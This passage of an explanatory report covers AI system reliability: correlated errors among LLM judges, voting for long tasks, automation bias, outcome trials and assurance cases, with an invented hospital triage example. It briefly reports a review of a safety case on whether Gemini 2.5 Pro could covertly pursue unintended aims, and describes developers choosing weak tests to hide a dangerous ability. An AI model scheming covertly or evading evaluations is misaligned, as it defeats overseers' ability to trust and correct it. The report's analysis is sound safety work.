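independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, since the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

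Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible. But the result was almost the same (2.0 votes) on a task with fixed answers, in which the judges picked the better of two responses. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide only four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks.

Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes by the study's calculation, yet the panel outperformed every one of its members. The correlation between errors also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely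 event happens, everyone who called it unlikely errs in the same direction.

A developer who claims that two checks are independent can test this by running both on the same known errors and counting how many both miss. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 1,200 errors with no joint miss to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.25%. Estimating the joint rate by multiplying the two separate miss rates takes much less data, but it assumes that the checks are independent, which is what the developer has to show.

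### Dependable systems from unreliable models

Under the right conditions, repetition can make a system far more reliable than its model. Meyerson and colleagues had a system solve a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves without an error.

The system treats every move as a separate small task. It asks a model for the move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also discards badly formatted replies, because a formatting error is a sign that the reasoning may be wrong too. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

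pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the vote is wrong about once in 96 million steps. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting.

Voting helps only if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If, on one type of step, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the vote reduces its chance of being right from 40% to 16%. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well because its steps are known in advance and each has one right answer, which is true of few hospital tasks.

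Retrying a step only when a check finds an error takes less computation than other forms of repetition. Suppose a check catches 90% of the errors of the agent that arranges operations, and the agent then retries the step with its usual 99% chance of success. About 0.11% of steps still go wrong, so the agent completes 98% of its 20-step tasks instead of 82%. If it repeats its mistake in half of the retries, it completes 90%. The check should come from outside the model if possible. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, cites a finding that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve and can get worse. In another study it describes, a model that was right 94% of the time corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while one that was right 66% of the time corrected 26.8%.

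A retry can also do damage if the first attempt has already taken effect. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state may make the same payment twice. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifier, but a language model writes the request again and may word it differently, so the identifiers may not match. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

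Limits on what an agent may do reduce the harm from errors rather than their number. If a hospital's agent can propose cancellations but not carry them out, a wrong proposal takes up a minute of a staff member's time. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) gives a similar example from aviation. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast seldom endangers a flight.

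### When every part works as specified

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that reliability and safety are different properties. Dulac, Marais and Leveson apply the engineering definition of reliability to single components, but they see safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how its components interact. For example, a valve can be reliable by itself, but examining it can't show whether a chemical plant is safe.

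Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, their movement produced false signals. The software treated these as a sign of landing, which is what its programmers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs would affect the software. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson puts the first Ariane 5 rocket in the same category because its reused software also met its specification.

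The X-ray software could cause harm in this way without any wrong outputs. Suppose it correctly moves every scan showing a collapsed lung to the top of the queue. On a busy ward, the other scans then wait longer, including one that shows an early cancer. The software has worked correctly and the radiologists have done their jobs, but that patient is diagnosed late because nobody set a maximum wait for unflagged scans.

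Extra safeguards may not prevent such accidents and can cause new problems. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its control software to protect against errors. All the software problems that testers found in flight came from the program that managed the two versions, and none from the control software itself.

A system can also be safe because a component is unreliable. Dulac and colleagues point out that operators have prevented accidents by ignoring instructions that turned out to be dangerous, whereas operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed their training and an accident resulted.

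Leveson's alternative method, STAMP, maps who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback they receive. Engineers then look for situations where a control action could be harmful. For the X-ray queue, they would ask who can see how long unflagged scans have waited and who can change their order. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends the method for AI but lists as an open question whether its usefulness carries over from other fields.

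Other researchers count harm as part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that industries such as aviation and nuclear power always link reliability to the consequences of failure, so they make limited harm one of the four dimensions of agent reliability. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations,

with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with high severity scores 0.99. So does one that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with low severity, although a hospital would much prefer the second agent. Reporting the two factors separately avoids this problem.

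Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that engineers already have a broader term, *dependability*, which covers reliability, safety and several other properties. They keep "reliability" because safety standards use that word for the behaviour Rabanser and colleagues study. Wang and colleagues prefer the older engineering terms and measure reliability and safety separately.

Much of this dispute is about words. If the item in the ISO definition is the whole hospital service, and the requirement includes diagnosing cancers in time, the late diagnosis is a failure that makes the service less reliable. Leveson's practical point still holds under this definition, because no set of test results for the parts would have revealed the problem. The safety score of Rabanser and colleagues would also miss the problem, since it counts harm only when an agent breaks a listed rule.

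### People as a check

Many organisations rely on human review to catch a model's errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that such review has allowed coding assistants to spread despite imperfect reliability, and that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The amount of protection a reviewer provides needs to be measured, just as it does for a second program.

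*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Errors of omission make a human reader less useful as a second check, because the reader becomes less careful in the cases that the software missed.

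Omissions are also hard to find from the output alone. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that a lawyer can look up every case an AI tool cites, but can't tell from the draft whether the tool left out a decisive one. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find it.

The size of automation bias varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on realistic tasks. Three of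 the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of bias. Results from online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem among radiologists, though these studies don't show that radiologists are free of it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a common measure of this bias, which is how often a person who first judged a case correctly switches to the system's wrong answer. This isolates the system's influence, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. The measure may therefore understate the bias in a hospital where the flag appears together with the scan.

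A reviewer can also do harm by changing correct outputs. Williams recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output, since a high acceptance rate alone may mean either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs but changes 2% of the right ones into wrong ones:

| In 1,000 outputs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
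|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 19 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 24 |

The reviewer improves the weaker model's results but more than doubles the stronger model's errors. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before the current generation of models, but the arithmetic in the table suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

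Showing the system's confidence can help reviewers decide what to check. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, seeing the AI's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can correct the errors they suspect only if they also know something the AI doesn't. The same condition applies to two programs, whose misses must not overlap too much.

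Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. According to *Trusting the Tool*, however, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out.

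Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. But people who are aware of the bias may still miss errors. A hospital could directly test whether its radiologists catch them by mixing scans with known wrong flags into their normal work and counting how many flags they correct.

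### Studies that measure outcomes

The most direct evidence about a system comes from comparing decisions and outcomes with and without it. For the X-ray software, a study could measure how long patients with a collapsed lung wait for a doctor and how many suffer complications. The study has to compare the software with the hospital's existing practice, because a system with many faults may still be an improvement. Such comparisons are often missing. Williams describes testimony from the general counsel of a legal aid organisation in New York, who had to use data from medicine because there were no comparative legal studies.

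A randomised trial assigns people to the new system or the usual practice by chance, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported such a trial in 2023, covering 80,033 Swedish women who attended breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, which is the usual practice. In the other, an AI system sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.1 in the other, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI-supported group. Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that patients benefit. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which required at least two years of follow-up.

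The cost of a trial depends largely on how common the outcome is. For the usual 5% standard (two-sided) and 80% power, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome without and with the system. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of patients who wait too long, a study needs about 900 patients in each group. To detect a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5%, it needs about 10,800. A hospital with 40 large collapsed lungs a month would need almost four years for the first study and 45 years for the second.

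Moving one patient up the queue moves others down, so a study can't randomise patients individually and treat the rest as unaffected. It would have to randomise whole hospitals or weeks, and results within each group are then likely to be correlated. With 50 patients per group and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is about 2, so the study needs about twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

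People may also use a system differently after a month than on the first day, perhaps because they have seen it fail. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to define and measure effects in this situation. It cites a cluster-randomised trial that reported faster antibiotic treatment and more accurate diagnosis with machine-learning alerts for sepsis. Time to antibiotics is closer to what patients care about than an AUC, but it does not measure survival.

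A trial shows the effect of the whole arrangement and may not reveal which part caused it. In the Swedish trial, the extra cancers could have come from the choice of scans for double reading, from the marks on the images or from both. A disappointing result is also hard to interpret. Suppose the X-ray software flags 95% of collapsed lungs, staff see 80% of those flags in time and doctors act promptly on 70% of the flags that staff see. Then 53% of patients with collapsed lungs benefit. Improving the software to 99% would raise this to 55%, while having staff see 95% of the flags in time would raise it to 63%. The hospital can find out which stage most needs improving only if it records each one during the trial, including whether every flag was correct.

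## How is the evidence combined into a case that the requirement is met?

Even a successful trial covers only certain outcomes, for one version of a system, in particular hospitals. The people who decide whether a system meets a reliability requirement therefore have to combine trials, tests, monitoring data and incident reports, and explain why this evidence together justifies their decision. Engineers call such a written argument an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* if it concerns safety.

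### The parts of an assurance case

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) presents an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva. If a beam becomes unstable, the system has to steer it into a large graphite block before the beam damages the machine. The table shows how part of the argument works.

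| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the system has some property | The block will safely absorb the beam |
| Context | Background that the claim depends on | The maximum heat load of the block's core |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt the claim | A very dense beam could overheat the block |
| Inference rule | Why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one | If the block can absorb one beam and cools down after each, it will never get too hot |
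| Evidence | Test results, records or procedures | A procedure that prevents a new experiment while the block may be too hot |
| Residual risk | A doubt that nobody has fully resolved | Seven doubts remained in this category after CERN's engineers had reviewed the case |

Other approaches usually leave out the inference rule. According to the NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, guidelines and standards essentially specify only what evidence to produce, while an assurance case adds an explicit argument. A reviewer can then challenge the argument as well as the evidence, for example by asking whether anything else could overheat the block.

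### From nuclear power to AI

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces them to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain to 1965. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed the structured form in the 1990s. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that standards for railways and cars require safety cases, and British civil aviation also uses them.

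Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes *SMIRK*, an experimental system that brakes cars for pedestrians and combines a safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about one day a week for three months reviewing a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The case's main claim was that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers praised its clear structure, but it did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition. They also could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included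 its tools and memory, or how long the case was meant to stay valid. An explicit argument can therefore still leave out the required function, the system or the time interval, all of which the ISO definition of reliability includes.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly write safety cases to justify a release, whereas safety engineers maintain them from the start of design until the system goes out of use. People trust aircraft engines because of decisions made throughout their development as well as test flights without crashes. AI developers can seldom predict from a design decision how a large neural network will behave, so they have to rely more on tests. They can still record which dangers influenced their choice of training data and safeguards.

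England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards that together suit the hospital examples well. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of a digital tool writes a safety case that every customer can use. Under DCB0160, each organisation that deploys the tool assesses the risks in its own setting. The manufacturer must share its report with the deployer, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, focus groups listed AI among the subjects that the standards do not cover adequately. The consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

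### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a *Validity Case* for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. An institution would have to justify each claim it bases a decision on, because good evidence for one claim may not support the next.

Their main example is an employer whose model predicts whether applicants would stay in a job for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. The plan assumes that the forecast is accurate, that it reveals an applicant's character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Accurate forecasts support only the first assumption. People also leave jobs because of working conditions or better offers.

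More data of the same kind may not settle the second claim. Let o be everything the employer can observe and z a hidden quality such as diligence. Any rule q(z | o) for inferring the quality gives a joint distribution

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o),

and summing over z always gives back p(o). The employer could know p(o) perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between two such rules. Incident counts have the same problem when nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. In both cases, someone has to bring in other evidence or justify an assumption that rules out the alternatives.

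The institution has to answer seven questions:

- What claim will support the decision, about which people, in what setting and over what period?
- Do the observations mean what the claim requires, and whose outcomes are missing?
- What else could explain them?
- Why does the evidence apply to these people and this workflow?
- What use does the evidence justify, compared with the alternatives?
- Who must respond if an affected person challenges the result?
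- Which failures or changes require a new validation, and who can suspend use?

The Validity Case adds responsibilities and consequences to the questions about construct, internal and external validity that apply to any measurement. Providers supply evidence of what the system can do and where it fails. Deployers have to justify using it locally and show how they make decisions with it in practice. An assessor then examines whether the evidence supports that use. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold, but want the parties to set the standard of evidence before testing, where feasible.

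They also oppose averaging the answers into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point could then hide a serious weakness on another. Instead, the assessor reaches one of four findings for each claim:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning, or nobody has found a sound way to measure it | Reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it |
| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on the system |
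| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use, investigate, and reconsider past decisions |

In the hiring example, the employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence, including from the guidance it gives managers. It also could not yet reject applicants automatically, because its outcome data cover only people hired under the old process. It could run a controlled trial or compare the model with a validated test of the work itself.

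Limits on use have to appear in the software and in staff procedures, because stating them only in the technical documentation may have little effect on what people do. If a defect is systematic, the institution has to reconsider similar cases as well as the one that revealed it.

Assessors have to judge whether evidence is insufficient or supports a limited use, and two assessors could disagree. The Validity Case is so far a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether assessors apply it consistently and whether it improves decisions.

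### An invented example: ranking patients for urgent review

Real safety cases exist for hospital AI. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) starts from four clinical hazards to examine a system that recommends sepsis treatment. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) works through a simulated sepsis model that gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count. The model might miss patients with unusual symptoms, so the safety team would enter the problem in its hazard log.

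This example and its figures are invented. A hospital has 400 adult ward patients. At the start of each 12-hour shift, a model ranks them by how urgently they need a visit from a team of critical-care nurses, who then visit the top 20. About four patients a day need urgent review. At present, nurses reach 60% of them in time. The contract says only that the model "shall be reliable".

The hospital first turns this phrase into a top claim with a stated context. The claim is that at least 75% of patients who need urgent review will get a visit within an hour of the ranking. The context is six months on the adult wards, with version 4.1 of the model and two nursing shifts a day. The hospital then divides the top claim into six claims that it can test separately.

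| Claim | Measure and threshold | Who sets the threshold | Who supplies the evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctors agree on who needed urgent review | Two doctors judge 200 records separately; Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 | Clinical safety officer | Hospital | New clinical guidelines |
| 2. The model finds these patients | At least 85% are in the top 20 | Medical board | Provider, from other hospitals; hospital, from a silent run | New version, monitoring alarm |
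| 3. Grave misses are rare | Fewer than 1% rank below 200th | Medical board | Provider and hospital | Any grave miss, new version |
| 4. The model works for each main patient group | At least 80% of each group are in the top 20 | Medical board, with patients' representatives | Hospital | New type of ward, new version |
| 5. The model copes with missing data | At least 80% are in the top 20 without blood results | Medical board | Provider | New laboratory or records system, new version |
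| 6. Nurses act on the ranking | They reach 90% of listed patients within an hour | Head of nursing | Hospital | New shift pattern, two weeks below 90% |

For claims 2 to 5, the whole 95% confidence interval has to meet the threshold. The case includes no claim about calibration, because the nurses use only the order of the list and never see a probability.

The hospital runs the model silently for three months, in which 360 patients need urgent review. The doctors' agreement on these judgements is 0.83, so claim 1 passes. The model puts 324 of the 360 (90%, with an interval from 86% to 93%) in the top 20, which is enough for claim 2. None of the 360 ranks below 200th, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.83% for claim 3. Claim 5 also passes.

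The evidence for Claim 4 is insufficient, in the terms of the Validity Case. Of 40 patients recovering from surgery, only 28 (70%) are in the top 20. The interval runs from 53% to 83%, so the true figure could still be above 80%. The hospital leaves surgical patients off the list and keeps the existing referral system for them, but continues to rank them silently to collect more cases. Removing them can only move other patients up the list, so the results for the other patients remain a fair minimum. The model found 296 of these 320 patients (92.5%). It had no grave misses among them, which puts the upper limit on the grave miss rate at 0.94%, still below 1%.

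The hospital cannot test claim 6 in a silent run, so it tries the ranking on a few wards. Nurses reach 460 of 500 listed patients within an hour, or 92%. The head of nursing accepts this result without requiring the whole interval to be above 90%, because managers can see delays and correct them quickly.

The hospital still has to explain why the six claims together support the top claim. Multiplying the thresholds for claims 2 and 6 gives 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, just above the required 75%. But this assumes that nurses are as prompt with patients who need urgent review as with everyone else on the list. Only about one listed patient in ten needs urgent review, so all the late visits could be to those patients. The hospital records this as a defeater and checks it against the trial, in which nurses reached 42 of 45 such patients in time. The hospital also records a residual risk that some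 patients needed help but their records don't show it.

The hospital approves the model for non-surgical wards for six months. In the fourth month, a patient who needs urgent review ranks 230th, which reopens claim 3. By then the hospital has records of about 750 non-surgical patients who needed review. One failure in 750 gives an upper limit of about 0.6%, so the claim still meets its threshold. The hospital also looks for the cause and finds that the model misread a missing value. The provider's correction creates version 4.2, which reopens claims 2 to 5. The hospital can test the new version on its saved records before collecting fresh ones. It doesn't need to repeat the work on claims 1 and 6 unless the list looks different to the nurses.

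### Why not use a single score or a checklist?

Suppose the hospital had instead averaged its main results: 90% of patients found, 100% without a grave miss, 70% for the weakest group, 86% without blood results and 92% of visits on time. The average is 87.6%, which is above a pass mark of 85%. The hospital would then have used the model on surgical wards too, where it might miss three in ten patients who need help.

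A composite score is still useful for shortlisting products or noticing that one is getting worse. Requiring a model to pass every test separately can also mean rejecting a good one. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, its chance of passing all six is 53%. The hospital can reduce this problem by using larger samples, and by collecting more data when a result is inconclusive instead of rejecting the model.

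A checklist might include an item on whether the provider had tested the model on different patient groups, and the hospital could tick "yes" without asking about the result. Even a checklist with thresholds would probably not prompt anyone to check whether the late visits were to the sickest patients. That question arises only when someone tries to derive the top claim from the others. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* draws a similar contrast between safety cases and compliance-based approaches, which are based on the assumption that a technology is safe if its maker has followed specific standards.

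Checklists take much less work, however, and inspectors can apply them the same way everywhere. Habli and colleagues mention researchers who would rather put the effort into highly prescriptive standards for particular fields. That makes sense where engineers already know the main ways a type of system fails. For newer systems, a hospital can use a checklist to make sure nobody has forgotten a subject, and an assurance case to argue that the answers are good enough.

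### Arguments built to confirm

The most common criticism is that people who write a case for their own system look for evidence in its favour. Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), AI developers who want to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability may test it on tasks less likely to bring that ability out.

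The usual reply is to make people look for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends appointing challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to record each doubt and how they resolved it, so that reviewers can check both. But developers can do this just for show, by listing weak doubts and dismissing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for every dismissal and the assumptions behind it, so that a change in those assumptions prompts a new review.

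Some researchers also put a number on their confidence in the whole case. One cautious rule adds up the doubts about each claim. If the hospital were 95% confident in each of its six claims, and certain that they implied the top claim, the six 5% doubts would add up to 30%, so it could be at least 70% confident in the top claim. The result depends on the confidence assigned to each claim, which is often an expert's guess. A NASA review of twelve methods for calculating confidence found that some could give implausible results. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have since presented a method they consider sound, but even a sound method cannot correct overconfident guesses.

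### Targets and paid assessors

A threshold in a contract gives the provider a reason to aim for it. In the invented example, the provider could satisfy claim 3 without helping anyone, by changing the model so that neglected patients rank 190th instead of 210th. The hospital can make this harder by testing on cases the provider has not seen and by checking how soon patients get a visit, which is the outcome it cares about.

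The assessor may have a similar incentive if the provider chooses and pays for the assessment. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

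The experiment changed several things at once, so the result can't be credited to independent payment alone. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than an AI system's reliability, but assessors can make remeasurement possible for AI if they keep the test cases and a second team reruns a sample. Mukundan and colleagues would require independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or institutional incentives threaten a credible review.

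### Cost

The case for the Large Hadron Collider took four people about three months, a small effort compared with the roughly $200 million CERN spent on the protection system. Hospitals, by contrast, use many cheaper products. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 83 digital tools per NHS organisation in England. If the local safety case for each tool took only ten working days, writing them all would take one person almost four years, not counting updates.

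Most of this work is not done. Among the deployed tools for which organisations reported their status, 17% had both the manufacturer's and the deployer's safety case, and 70% had neither. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes a follow-up study, which found that organisations had on average one full-time clinical safety officer, and that the role was often added to another job. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. The researchers recommend combining central assessment with local risk management. Hospitals could then share evidence on claims such as 2, 3 and 5 and spend their own time on local patients and procedures.

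### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the supporting evidence poor. Much of it consists of interviews and accounts of successful projects. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), practitioners complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. They found the approach useful for communicating safety arguments, but this doesn't show that it reduced accidents.

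Viger and colleagues tried to measure usefulness more directly. Working from public documents, they identified 102 relevant doubts about the collider's protection system, and CERN's engineers agreed with all of them. The engineers' review revealed six more that the team had missed or misjudged, so the team calculated a recall of 94%. This figure leaves out any doubt that neither group thought of. The public documents did not address ten of the doubts, but CERN may still have been aware of them. Three of the four people who built the case work for a company that specialises in assurance cases, and the study did not compare the method with any other.

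There is even less evidence about AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) tried a framework on two real systems, but members of the research team applied it themselves and describe the results as early evidence. *R-BED* (2026), another framework for continuous assurance, comes with software that passes its tests, but no independent study has examined whether using the framework improves outcomes.

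Habli and colleagues argue that the useful question is whether, and when, safety cases work better than other ways of spending the same money. The NHS could help answer it, because more than 10,000 tools still lack documented assurance. Hospitals could choose at random which to assess first, then count the failures that independent checks find in those tools and in the rest. Comparing reported incidents between tools with and without safety cases would be misleading, because organisations with active safety officers probably also report more incidents.
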